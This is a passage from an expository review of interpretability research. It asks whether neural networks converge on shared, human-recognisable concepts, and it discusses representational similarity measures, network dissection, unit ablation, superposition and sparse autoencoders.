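Ratzon and Barak found similar effects in nonlinear networks. In one test, a network received a handwritten digit and a number and had to draw a digit equal to their sum. The drawings looked correct whether the horizon was short or long. But networks trained with longer horizons did better on combinations left out of training, and a linear probe could read the sum more easily from their activations.

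This result supports the optimist's view, because position along a row is a human concept and the network learned it without a label for it. But the result depends heavily on the task. An image classifier gives one label per picture and doesn't have to predict many steps ahead, and even a predictor may not learn a map if it only has to predict one step ahead. The concept also appears as a direction in the hidden layer, so the result doesn't imply that a single unit represents it.

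Sometimes the training method affects convergence more than the amount of data does. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of linear autoencoders, which compress an input and then reconstruct it. With plain gradient descent, none of the 48 pairs agreed closely on which inputs were near one another or how far apart they were, regardless of the number of training examples. With a penalty on large weights, the pairs agreed reliably once each network had at least 4,096 examples. This fits Braun and colleagues' finding that networks with small activations and weights have more orderly representations.

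### The Platonic and natural abstraction hypotheses

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks trained on different kinds of data, for different purposes, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things. In this analogy, photographs and texts are the shadows, and the networks come to represent the world that produced them.

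Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect models' representations to converge. First, the more tasks a model is trained on, the fewer representations are good enough for all of them. Second, if there is a best representation, larger networks are more likely to be able to express it and to find it. Third, deep networks tend towards simple solutions, and Huh and colleagues expect this tendency to grow with network size.

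They also prove convergence in an idealised world, for networks that learn to tell observations that occur close together in time from random pairs. In these networks, the similarity between two observations a and b comes to equal, up to a constant,

log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))]

If leopards appear in 1% of scenes, acacia trees in 2% and both in 0.1%, they appear together five times as often as they would if they were independent, and the logarithm of that ratio is about 1.6. When every event has exactly one picture and one description, the pictures of any two events occur together as often as their descriptions do, so a network trained on pictures and one trained on text learn the same similarities. Real pictures and texts don't match one to one. Huh and colleagues note, for example, that it is hard to photograph "I believe in the freedom of speech".

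In their tests of real networks, Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models. The models that did well on more tasks had more similar internal representations. The researchers then compared language models with vision models, using Wikipedia pictures and their captions. The better a language model predicted text, the more closely the similarities between its representations of the captions matched those between a vision model's representations of the pictures. But the highest alignment score was only 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, and Huh and colleagues leave open whether that is strong agreement with some noise or weak agreement.

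Huh and colleagues define reality as a probability distribution over events. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) objects that a distribution isn't a representation, so it is unclear how representations could converge on it. One can avoid this objection by saying that the networks converge on one another because they all approximate the same distribution.

The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is that the physical world has summaries that are useful to almost any observer, and that these correspond to concepts people use. His standard example is a gas. Its molecules move so chaotically that, after a short time, the energy, volume and number of particles contain everything that helps predict what the gas will do.

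Wentworth calls a summary of a system a natural latent if it meets two conditions. The parts of the system must be nearly independent given the summary, and it must be possible to work out the summary from only some of the parts. The temperature of a well-stirred bath is an example. Thermometers at opposite ends give the same reading, and anyone who knows the temperature learns almost nothing more about one end by examining the other. Observers who describe the bath in different terms could therefore all arrive at its temperature.

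The mathematics shows what follows if such summaries exist, but whether "leopard", "furniture" or "justice" is one of them is an empirical question. A summary's usefulness can also depend on the scale of observation. Temperature, for example, is of little use to an observer that tracks single molecules over very short times.

### Two measures of similarity

Two networks rarely have the same number of units, so researchers compare how each network relates the same inputs to one another. Nearest-neighbour overlap measures how often inputs that are close together in one network are also close together in the other. For each input, researchers list the k nearest other inputs in each network and calculate the share that appears in both lists. They then average this share over all inputs.

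Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares the whole pattern of similarities. One first subtracts each unit's average activation, then calculates the table of similarities between inputs, HᵀH, for each network. If K and K′ are the two tables,

CKA = Σ_ij K_ij K′_ij / √(Σ_ij K_ij² × Σ_ij K′_ij²)

When each network has a single unit, CKA equals the square of the ordinary correlation between the two units. The table below gives the activations of three such networks for six photographs and compares each network with the first, using one nearest neighbour.

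| Network | Leopard | Cheetah | Zebra | Car | Truck | Bus | Neighbour overlap | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 1 | 3 | 20 | 21 | 23 | 1 | 1 |
| Second | 0 | 1 | 3 | 20 | 21 | 100 | 1 | 0.51 |
| Third | 0 | 3 | 1 | 20 | 23 | 21 | 0 | 0.97 |

The second network puts the bus much farther away, but the bus's nearest neighbour is still the truck, so the nearest-neighbour overlap is perfect while CKA is only 0.51. The third network keeps animals and vehicles well apart but changes which items are nearest to each other within each group, so the overlap is zero and CKA is close to 1.

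Rotating a layer's activations changes neither score, so high scores are not evidence that the networks' units match each other, let alone human concepts.

### Correcting for chance agreement

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that larger networks can get higher similarity scores just because of their size. When layers have many units relative to the number of inputs, their CKA is positive even if they are unrelated, and it rises with layer width. Huh and colleagues used 1,024 pairs of pictures and captions, and some of the layers they compared had several times that many units. Neighbour overlap has much less of this problem, because with 10 neighbours among 1,024 inputs, the overlap expected by chance is about 0.01 whatever the width.

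Network depth is a second source of distortion, because researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two 12-layer networks allow 144 comparisons and two 40-layer networks allow 1,600, so the deeper pair is more likely to get a high score by chance.

To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the data so that pictures no longer went with their own captions, and repeated the whole comparison, including the choice of the best layers. After many shuffles, they set a threshold τ that chance would exceed only about 5% of the time. The calibrated version of a score s, when 1 is the highest possible score, is

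max(0, (s − τ) / (1 − τ))

Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models. It lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. In a further test, the models matched in which inputs were neighbours but not in the distances between them. The researchers therefore propose that networks converge only on local neighbourhoods, which they call the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

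*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that this comparison changes two things at once, because neighbour overlap is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. The paper adds a global measure that ignores exact distances. It finds the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs in each network and counts the links that the two sets share. After calibration, this score also rose with the models' capacity. The rise was weaker when the lengths of the links had to agree as well, and requiring distances to agree had the same effect on neighbour overlap.

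However, the shortest connecting set includes each input's link to its nearest neighbour. Shi and colleagues found that these links made up about 88% of the links that vision and language models shared. The new measure therefore mostly repeats the old one and is weak evidence that the models agree on the global layout.

Shi and colleagues also dispute the calibration. The CKA expected from shuffled data is

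√(R × R′) / (m − 1)

where m is the number of inputs, and R and R′ are the effective numbers of directions in the two layers. With 1,024 inputs, it is about 0.1 if both layers have 100 effective directions and 0.39 if both have 400. When one takes the highest score over all layers, the threshold follows the layers with the most directions, even if the highest real score comes from other layers.

If a small model scores 0.50 with a threshold of 0.30, and a large one scores 0.55 with a threshold of 0.45, their calibrated scores are 0.29 and 0.18, so calibration reverses their ranking. Shi and colleagues tested four families of language models this way. The table shows the average rank correlation between a language model's size and its highest CKA with each vision model.

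| Language models | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

When they instead compared fixed layers, either in the middle of the network or at the end, the trend in CKA had the same sign before and after calibration in all four families. They conclude that global convergence "remains open", which is right because their own results are also fragile. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA had only three sizes each, too few to establish a trend. In the middle layers of BLOOMZ, scaling the activations in another common way changed the trend in CKA from 0.70 to −1.00 and the trend in neighbour overlap from 0.84 to −0.92.

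Shi and colleagues also proved that two training objectives can produce networks whose distances all fall in the same order but have different values. In one example, squared distances of 1 and 2 in the first network become about 1.26 and 1.73 in the second. Stretching or compressing distances in this way accounted for almost none of the mismatch between the real vision and language models they compared, although it would have explained the Aristotelian pattern.

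### Agreement on cars but not on which car

Neighbour overlap remains after calibration, but what it shows depends on how many inputs the neighbours are chosen from. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with much larger collections. With 10 neighbours, the overlap between one vision model and one language model fell from 0.135 among 1,024 pictures and captions to 0.008 among 15 million.

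In a small collection, a car's nearest neighbour may be the only other car, so it is the same in both models. In a large one, the nearest neighbour may be a car photographed from the same angle in the vision model and a caption about the same make of car in the language model. Koepke and colleagues found that pairs of models trained on the same kind of data kept their overlap in nearest neighbours as the collection grew. They conclude that vision and language models share broad categories but organise the details differently. They also found that the match with vision models no longer improves in recent, stronger language models.

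Shi and colleagues reply that agreement fell at least partly because the test compares inputs at a finer scale in a larger collection. Ten neighbours are about 1% of 1,024 inputs but less than a millionth of 15 million. Koepke and colleagues also found that agreement stayed stable when the number of neighbours was always 1% of the collection. The two groups mostly disagree about what counts as convergence. Coarse agreement may be enough for shared concepts, since "car" is a coarse category, and two people can both have the concept while disagreeing about which cars are most alike.

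### Untrained networks

In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) found that trained language models were less alike than untrained ones. If networks become alike because they learn about the same world, training should have the opposite effect. They compared 14 trained models with untrained, randomly weighted versions on 800 reasoning problems. Average similarity between models, measured by CKA, was 0.864 for the untrained versions and 0.612 for the trained ones. Neighbour overlap was also higher for the untrained versions, at 0.592 compared with 0.435.

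The overlap is far too high to come from width, since chance would give less than 0.01. Usama and Chang attribute it to the architecture. The models are all transformers, and even with random weights they process the same text in similar ways. A high similarity score therefore doesn't show that two models have learned the same thing.

Similarity between models does not show that they are accurate. Usama and Chang found that the average similarity (CKA) was 0.897 on problems that at most 4 of the 14 models solved, compared with 0.830 on problems that at least 10 solved. Mathematics was an exception, with 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones, perhaps because there are few correct ways to do a calculation. The models were also much more alike in the earlier layers than in the layers after a probe could first predict whether the answer would be right.

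These results don't rule out shared learned features. Untrained networks may resemble one another for reasons that disappear during training, and trained networks may then resemble one another because they have learned the same features. A single similarity score isn't enough to tell these two causes apart.

### Shared data and shared mistakes

Even agreement that comes from training may reflect the training data more than the world. Most vision and language models learn from photographs people chose to take and texts they chose to write. Huh and colleagues add that researchers often try to build systems that perform and reason like people, which could also make the systems' representations more human-like. Both influences make a match with human concepts more likely, but they weaken the inference from predictive success to shared concepts, because a network that predicted equally well from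 other data might not have the same features.

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy, 2026) reports one way that data affects agreement between models. Language models agreed more with text-embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers, about common English words than about rare ones. The pattern fits an error that shrinks with the square root of a word's frequency, so a word four times as common would have half the error.

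One proposal is that models share a list of attributes for each object, such as "striped" and "four-legged" for a zebra. Attributes extracted with sparse autoencoders often agreed better between vision and language models than the original activations did, which supports the idea that models have features in common. But an autoencoder's attributes are whatever reproduces the activations well, and people may not have words for them.

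Agreement between networks doesn't show what a shared feature represents either. Landau and Keren apply Fodor's disjunction problem to the Platonic hypothesis. If a hundred networks all place foxes at dusk among the cats, their agreement doesn't show whether they are misclassifying the foxes. The networks could equally well agree because they all use the same unfamiliar texture. Comparing networks only with one another can't rule this out, so showing that a shared feature matches a human concept requires evidence from people.

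### Comparisons with human judgments

The most common test shows a person pictures of three objects and asks which is the odd one out. *Human-like Cognitive Generalization for Large Models via Brain-in-the-loop Supervision* (2025) describes the main collection of these judgments, THINGS, which has 4.7 million from 12,340 people about 1,854 objects. A network's answer is the object left out of the pair with the highest similarity score in the network. If the scores are 8 for leopard and cheetah, 3 for leopard and car, and 2 for cheetah and car, the answer is the car. Random guessing would match a person's choice a third of the time.

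Du and colleagues asked language models the same kind of question. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* reports that they summarised the answers with 66 dimensions and found strong alignment with people. But language models learn from what people write about objects, so this result doesn't separate the effect of predicting well from that of learning from people.

In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) tested whether the features that models share are also the ones people recognise. They showed 22,248 pictures of the THINGS objects to 162 vision models and made a table of the similarities between pictures for each model. They broke each table into 50 dimensions, each of which gives every picture a weight of zero or more. For example, one dimension might give high weights to food and another to red things. They then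 measured how consistently each dimension reappeared in the other models.

Volunteers looked at the 64 pictures with the highest weights on each of 1,059 dimensions and said what the pictures had in common. They found no clear pattern in 78% of the dimensions that few models shared, but in only 4% of the most widely shared ones. In 80% of the most widely shared dimensions, they saw a common object or meaning, sometimes along with a similar appearance. Models with more of the widely shared dimensions also better predicted human similarity judgments and the activity of neurons in macaque visual cortex.

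This is much better evidence for the optimist than a high similarity score, because it connects what models share with what people recognise. It also suggests that training produces the shared dimensions, since dimensions in untrained networks rarely matched those in trained ones. Usama and Chang asked instead whether untrained networks resemble one another.

But dimensions found in only one model contributed just as much to that model's similarities as shared ones did. The correlation between how widely a dimension was shared and how much it contributed was only 0.01. A model can therefore have many features that people recognise and still rely heavily on others that they don't. Mahner and colleagues also required the weights to be non-negative, partly because this makes dimensions easier to interpret. They did not remove any dimension from a network to see whether the network's answers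 changed, so the study doesn't show that the dimensions have a functional role.

The link with predictive success is weaker still. Mahner and colleagues found that neither a model's performance nor its size, architecture, training data or objective explained how many widely shared dimensions it had. *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models* (2026), by contrast, reports that vision models that did better on new data were more similar to one another and to the human visual cortex. Both findings can hold, because a model's overall pattern of activity can become more brain-like without more of its individual dimensions being widely shared. Mahner and colleagues' measure is closer to the claim about concepts because it counts individual dimensions.

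Human judgments also vary as a standard. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026) draws on older work by the psychologist Amos Tversky, who found that people's judgments of similarity depend on context and can be asymmetric. A zebra goes with a horse if the third picture is a car, but it might go with a striped shirt if the third picture is a plain shirt. A network with one fixed similarity for each pair can't capture these changes. Letting a model's similarities vary with context brought its choices closer to people's.

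*Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (2026) compared language models with the brain activity that speakers and listeners share. Features of meaning taken from the models predicted this shared activity well, but the models organised and weighted those features differently from people. The study calls the convergence significant but incomplete, and suggests that the missing part is tied more closely to human experience than to patterns in text.

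## Evidence that single units carry human concepts

Rotating a layer leaves its similarity scores unchanged, so convergence between networks can't show whether one unit or a combination of many carries a concept, and researchers have to examine the units themselves. Much of this work dates from before 2021, and most of it tests either coactivation or functional role, but not both. Researchers found many units that partly match a human concept, and small groups of units on which particular answers depend, but rarely a single unit that clearly met both conditions.

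### Images that activate a unit most

Activation maximisation searches for the input that makes a chosen unit as active as possible. The search uses the same kind of slopes as back-propagation, but it keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the pixels. It starts from random noise and repeats the step

x ← x + η ∂a/∂x

where x is the image, a is the unit's activation and η is a small step size. Suppose a unit in the first layer receives two inputs with weights of 3 and −4. Among inputs of length 1, the one that activates it most is (0.6, −0.8), which gives 5. The result is simply a scaled copy of the weights. Deeper units have no such formula, and an unrestricted search often ends in meaningless patterns, so researchers add penalties that favour natural-looking images.

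Many of the resulting images resemble familiar things such as dog heads or wheels, and Freiesleben credits them with popularising the idea that units carry concepts. He doubts that one image is representative of a unit, because the result varies with the starting noise, the penalties and the exact goal of the search. Three runs on one unit in InceptionV1 produced shapes that people might see as cat heads, car fronts and bee bodies. People also tend to find familiar objects in ambiguous pictures and may miss a texture that affects the unit more. Räz adds that the search can get stuck at an image that is better than similar ones but not the best overall.

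An image made by activation maximisation is evidence about coactivation at one extreme input, and it doesn't show what the network does with the unit. For the curve units in InceptionV1, Olah and colleagues also checked which photographs and computer-drawn curves activated the units, how later units used them, and whether weights set by hand could do the same job. Those checks answer most of the objections for curves, but few other units have been studied as closely.

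### The sentiment neuron

The sentiment neuron was an early example of a unit that seemed to carry a human concept. In 2017 Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever at OpenAI trained a network to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon product reviews, without labels showing which reviews were positive. A threshold on one of its 4,096 units classified film reviews as positive or negative with 92.3% accuracy, compared with 92.9% for a classifier that used all the units. When the researchers fixed the unit at a high or low value, the network wrote positive or negative reviews.

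The sentiment neuron therefore did well on coactivation and had some effect on the output. In 2019 Donnelly and Roegiest tested whether it was necessary. Removing it from the inputs of a sentiment classifier hardly reduced accuracy, and 100 randomly chosen units could do better than the sentiment neuron alone. Information about sentiment was evidently spread across the layer. But this test removed the neuron only from a separate classifier's inputs, so it doesn't undermine the evidence that the neuron affected the text the language model wrote.

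### Network dissection and the overlap score

Activation maximisation depends on people's impressions of an image. Network dissection, which Bau and colleagues introduced in 2017, replaces those impressions with a score. It uses 1,197 visual concepts, including objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. For most of them, people had marked the exact pixels that show the concept.

For each unit, the method keeps only the positions where the activation is in the unit's top 0.5% across the whole collection. It then compares these positions with those that people marked for a concept. The score is the intersection over union (IoU), the area in both regions divided by the area in at least one:

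IoU = |M ∩ L| / |M ∪ L|

Here M is the region where the unit is highly active, L is the labelled region, and areas are added up over all relevant pictures. If people mark 100 pixels as airplane, the unit is highly active on 60 pixels, and 40 pixels are in both regions, the score is 40 / (100 + 60 − 40) = 0.33. The table gives three more cases.

| Unit | Labelled pixels | Active pixels | Pixels in both | IoU |
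|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active on one part of the airplane only | 100 | 20 | 20 | 0.20 |
| Active on the whole airplane and much else | 100 | 500 | 100 | 0.20 |
| Mostly active elsewhere | 100 | 100 | 8 | 0.04 |

The first two units get the same score, although one responds only to airplanes and the other responds mostly to other things. Fixing the active region at 0.5% of positions also limits the score. If a concept covers 2% of the positions, even a unit whose active region lies entirely inside it can score at most 0.25.

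Each unit gets the label of its best-matching concept, provided the score is above 0.04. Bau and colleagues trained AlexNet, an image network from 2012, to recognise places, then asked people to judge its units' labels. In the last convolutional layer, people had already agreed on descriptions for 194 of 256 units. For these units, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the descriptions written by people. The figures were lower in the first layer, at 37% and 82%, partly because the catalogue had few suitable names for simple patterns.

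### Rotating the layer

In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, individual units match more human concepts than random mixtures of those units do. Bau and colleagues tested this because earlier researchers had claimed that mixtures match concepts just as well. They applied a random rotation to the layer's 256 activations, which made each new coordinate a mixture of all the original units. The number of distinct concepts that matched a coordinate fell by 80%.

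The effect of rotation is the best evidence from network dissection that individual units matter. If human concepts had been equally easy to find in every direction, rotation would have made no difference. Training had aligned some concepts with individual units, which is plausible because functions such as ReLU act on each unit separately.

The same experiment also shows that accuracy is weaker evidence that units carry concepts, because later layers can undo the rotation. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, retrained AlexNet's later layers on the rotated activations. Accuracy was 51.7%, compared with 51.9% when they retrained the layers without the rotation.

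Batch normalisation, a common training technique that rescales activations, also greatly reduced the number of matched concepts in AlexNet, while slightly raising its accuracy from 50.0% to 50.5%. However, networks with more object detectors tended to do better when researchers reused their layers for new tasks. That correlation came largely from the difference between networks trained on human labels and networks trained on tasks such as solving picture puzzles. The networks trained on human labels had more object detectors and were more accurate, so the labels could have caused both differences.

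### How close the matches are

Freiesleben finds the scores unimpressive. He objects that 0.04 is a very low threshold, chosen without explanation. If the active and labelled regions are the same size, a score of 0.04 means that only about 8% of each lies inside the other. Bau and colleagues partly justify the threshold by reporting that the ranking of networks stays the same at other thresholds. This supports using it to compare networks, but it doesn't show that a unit scoring just above it detects the concept in its label.

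Two results pages from the project show how easily units can pass the IoU threshold. According to MIT CSAIL's *166/384 units covering 20 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04*, nearly half the units in one AlexNet layer were above the threshold after about 1,100 training steps, long before most object detectors appeared. At least 18 of them were labeled "grass", with scores from 0.10 to 0.14, but at that stage they may have been responding to something as simple as green texture. MIT CSAIL's *49/384 units covering 17 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04* covers a rotated layer, where one arbitrary mixture of units scored 0.17 for "grid".

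The best units score well above the threshold. The highest score among the examples on the Bau and colleagues project page is 0.293, for a train unit in ResNet, a much deeper image network. This agrees with Freiesleben's figure of about 0.3. The two airplane units shown for ResNet score 0.172 and 0.156. A unit in GoogLeNet scores 0.144 for airplanes, but it also responds to white ellipsoids.

Freiesleben also says that up to 37 units in ResNet match "airplane". Zhou, Bau and Torralba, in *Quantifying Interpretations of Deep Visual Representations*, report that airplane is the most common label in a ResNet trained on places, but they don't give its count. They found 774 object-detecting units for 84 objects, an average of about nine units per object. This repetition counts against the idea that each concept has a single unit, though the units could specialise in different kinds of airplane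 or different views of one.

But another of his criticisms, that only a small fraction of ResNet's units score above 0.04 for any concept, seems too strong. The layer has 2,048 units, so 774 would be about 38%, even before counting units that match textures, parts or colours. The fraction is small only if one counts distinct concepts instead of units.

A low overlap score can also understate how well a unit detects a concept. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) repeated the analysis on VGG-16, a network trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene, but used a separate segmentation network instead of human annotators to mark the concepts. The segmentation network's average IoU on objects was only 0.234, so some of the disagreement between units and labels could come from errors in the labels.

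One unit in VGG-16 had an IoU of 0.09 for airplanes, but a threshold on its peak activation separated pictures of airplanes from pictures of other objects with 85.6% balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two groups). The unit's activation can therefore indicate that a picture contains an airplane without covering the airplane's whole outline.

Even this figure doesn't make it an airplane unit in the strict sense. The test used ImageNet, where only two of the 1,000 classes are airplanes. If the unit is equally accurate on airplanes and other pictures, then in a set with one picture from each class, it would flag about 1.7 of the two airplanes and about 144 other pictures. Only around 1% of the pictures that activate it above the threshold would show airplanes. A higher threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more airplanes.

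A unit's best label can also depend on how much of its activity researchers count. Two units in the 2017 work matched paintings and horses when the researchers counted only the strongest activations, but the best label for both was "brown" when they included weaker ones. The rest of the network also receives the weaker activations, so a label based on the top 0.5% of activations may describe only a small part of what the unit contributes.

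Räz points out that even the best-matching label may be wrong, because network dissection can only choose labels from its catalogue. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the method will miss a unit for the corner of a room, which has no label, or for the leg of a wooden stool, which covers too little of a chair to match the label "chair". These omissions could hide units that match human concepts as well as lead to wrong labels.

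### Removing units from a classifier

In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) tested the functional role of units in AlexNet by switching them off one at a time and measuring the effect on each class. Removing a unit that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and 15 for bedrooms.

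These figures are compatible because each class is a small part of the test. If removing a unit lowered accuracy on one of 365 classes by 50 points and didn't affect the others, overall accuracy would fall by 50/365, or about 0.14 points. The largest drop for a single class in the last convolutional layer was 50 points. For more than half of the layer's units, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points.

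Freiesleben calls these effects relatively small and gives an average loss of around 8% in class performance, a figure that does not appear in the text of the 2018 paper. That paper reports a loss of over 10 points in at least one class for more than half the units. This result sounds larger because it uses the worst-affected class for each unit, and with 365 classes, the worst loss can be large even if the typical loss is small.

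Zhou and colleagues also removed random directions as a control. Removing a single unit hurt accuracy on its worst-affected classes more than removing a random direction did. These classes were often related to what the unit responded to. For instance, removing a unit that responded to waterfalls made the network worse at recognizing waterfalls, fountains and hot springs.

They then removed several units at once, choosing those whose removal most reduced accuracy on a given class. Removing the first five lowered that accuracy by 28 points on average, and removing the first ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing random units made almost no difference. Freiesleben suggests that removing all 37 airplane units from ResNet would probably have only a minor effect on its ability to detect airplanes. Nobody seems to have tested this, and the cumulative losses in AlexNet make the prediction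 doubtful.

Bau and colleagues found that VGG-16 depends even more clearly on small groups of units. The four units most important for recognising a ski resort responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. The researchers measured how accurately the network told ski resorts from all other scenes, where guessing would give 50%.

| Units left in the layer | Accuracy on ski resorts |
|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% |
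| All except the 4 most important | 64.0% |
| All except the 20 most important | 53.5% |
| Only the 20 most important | 77.7% |

Removing the 20 units lowered accuracy across all 365 classes only slightly, from 53.3% to 52.6%. The researchers chose the units using training pictures and tested them on other pictures, so the result isn't just a matter of picking the worst cases after the fact. When they repeated the experiment for every class, removing each class's 20 most important units left an average accuracy of 53.0%.

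The same units helped to explain adversarial examples. In one attack, a change too faint for people to see made the network classify an image of a ski resort as a bedroom. The change lowered the activations of the snow, mountain, house and tree units and raised those of the bed, head and sofa units. Across 1,000 attacked images, the units whose activations changed most were those most important to the old and new classes.

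These experiments support the view that small groups of units have a functional role, and some of the units also match human concepts. The experiments are weaker evidence that a single unit carries a concept. The 20 units for ski resorts were the ones whose removal hurt performance most, regardless of their labels. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) found that some units mattered to most classes, some to only a few, and some to none.

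### Whether selective units help

Class selectivity measures how strongly a unit prefers one output class. If its average activation is x̄ₖ for pictures of class k and x̄₋ₖ for all other classes, its selectivity for that class is

(x̄ₖ − x̄₋ₖ) / (x̄ₖ + x̄₋ₖ)

A unit whose activation averages 6 on hangars and 2 on everything else scores 0.5. A score of 1 means the unit is active for only one class, and 0 means its average activation is the same for every class.

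In 2018 Morcos and colleagues found that highly selective units were no more important to overall accuracy than other units, and warned that studying them might be misleading. Zhou and colleagues confirmed the result for overall accuracy. They differed mostly in also measuring accuracy on individual classes, and found that removing a more selective unit tended to do more damage to its worst-affected class.

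Both studies examined networks after training. Leavitt and Morcos (2020) instead changed selectivity during training by adding a term to the loss that rewarded or penalised it. Penalising selectivity raised the test accuracy of one ResNet by more than two percentage points. In another, they cut selectivity by more than half without losing accuracy. Rewarding selectivity made the networks perform worse. According to Freiesleben, a follow-up found that lower selectivity made networks more robust to natural changes in images, but higher selectivity could help against some adversarial attacks.

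These results show that accurate networks don't need units devoted to single classes. They are weaker evidence about units for concepts, because a concept differs from an output class. A useful airplane unit in a scene classifier should respond to airfields, hangars and runways, so its class selectivity may be low. Bau and colleagues found that the units that matched visual concepts most closely were those important to many classes.

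However, training methods that spread information across many units do affect concept units. When Zhou and colleagues used dropout, randomly switching off half of a layer's units in each training step, far fewer units matched a concept and no single unit mattered as much to any class. The network still recognised places, but its accuracy fell by 2%.

### Trees and doors in generated images

Freiesleben thinks networks that generate images are more promising than classifiers, because drawing a scene requires more concepts than naming it. In 2020 Bau and colleagues tested a generative adversarial network (GAN) that had learned to draw churches and their surroundings without any labels. They picked the 20 units in one layer whose activity best matched trees in the finished pictures, then switched those units off. The area covered by trees fell by 53.3%. Buildings stayed in place, and the network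 drew walls and windows where trees had hidden them.

This experiment comes closer to testing both conditions together, since the researchers chose the units by coactivation and then tested their functional role. But turning off 20 units removed only about half the trees, so other parts of the network must also help draw them.

They also forced 20 door units to be highly active at chosen places. Doors appeared on buildings, in a size and style that suited each one, but hardly ever in trees or the sky. The units' effect therefore depended on activity elsewhere in the network, so the network's concept of a door depends partly on the surroundings.

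The results also varied between objects. In *GAN Dissection* (2018), switching off 20 of 512 units erased most of the pixels showing people, curtains or windows in pictures of conference rooms. A similar change made tables and chairs smaller but did not remove them.

### Superposition

Units that respond to several unrelated things are hard to explain if each unit stands for one concept. Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic used small networks in 2022 to study the superposition hypothesis, according to which a network that needs more features than it has units stores them in directions that overlap slightly.

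Suppose a layer has two units and has to represent three features. It can give each feature a direction of length 1, with 120° between any two:

v₁ = (1, 0), v₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), v₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

To read a feature, the next layer multiplies the activations by that feature's direction, adds up the products and replaces a negative total with zero. If only the first feature is present, the totals are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so the readings are 1, 0 and 0, which is correct. If the first two are present, the activations are (0.5, 0.87) and the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so the network detects both features at half strength.

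This arrangement works well when features are rare. If each feature appears independently in 1% of inputs, only about 1% of the inputs with any feature have more than one. If each appears in half of inputs, that share rises to 57%, and the readings are often wrong. Leopards, trumpets and road signs are each absent from most photographs, so a network might save space by storing them this way.

In the example, neither unit represents only one feature. The first unit's activation changes with all three features, and switching it off disrupts the readings for all three. If large networks also share units among features, we would expect low overlap scores and units that respond to both cats and cars. Räz reports a similar suggestion from Goh and colleagues, that mixed units might let a network pack concepts more efficiently.

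Superposition is only one possible explanation for a mixed unit. The sum-and-difference network had as many units as features, yet its units still mixed them. A unit that appears mixed might also track a single feature that people have no word for.

### From units to sparse autoencoders

If features are directions, researchers need a way to find them without knowing in advance what to look for. Probes and concept activation vectors require examples of a concept. A sparse autoencoder requires only a large collection of activations from the network. For a layer's activations h, it computes a longer list of numbers f and uses them to reconstruct h:

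f = max(0, W₁h + b₁) and ĥ = W₂f + b₂

A common version trains the weights to minimise

|h − ĥ|² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

The first term penalises reconstruction errors. The second penalises activity, so that only a few entries of f are active at a time. Each entry has its own direction, a column of W₂ that researchers usually keep at a fixed length. In the example with three features in two units, an autoencoder with three entries could use v₁, v₂ and v₃ as its directions. Each entry would then respond to one feature whenever that feature appeared alone.

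In 2023 Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic used this method to break a layer of 512 units in a small language model into more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. People found the features easier to interpret than the original units. Barez and colleagues write that by mid-2024 researchers could extract features from models with billions of parameters.

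The change replaces the claim that the network's own units carry concepts with a similar hope, that each concept has its own entry in a list. But part of the list's structure comes from the penalty. Suppose that red and triangular shapes have directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). Representing a red triangle with two separate entries would require an activation of 1 for each, for a total penalty of 2. A single "red triangle" entry, pointing halfway between them, would need an activation of only √2, about 1.41. If red triangles are common and the autoencoder has room for the combined entry, the penalty favours it even if the network represents colour and shape separately.

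Williams and colleagues describe a related problem called feature splitting. Autoencoders with different settings divide the same activations into coarser or finer features, and researchers have no principled way to choose between the results.

### Retraining the autoencoder

If an autoencoder finds features that are really in a network, a second autoencoder trained on the same activations should find them too. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this on Llama 3 8B, a language model from Meta. They trained autoencoders with about 131,000 features on the same data, changing only the random starting weights. The runs shared only about 30% of their features. They found similar instability in three language models, though one older type of autoencoder was more consistent.

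The language model was the same every time, so the instability came from the method of measurement. The unshared features may still be meaningful, but a researcher can't treat one autoencoder's list as the complete set of concepts in a model. Paulo and Belrose recommend regarding the list as a useful way to divide up the activations, not as the features the model truly uses.

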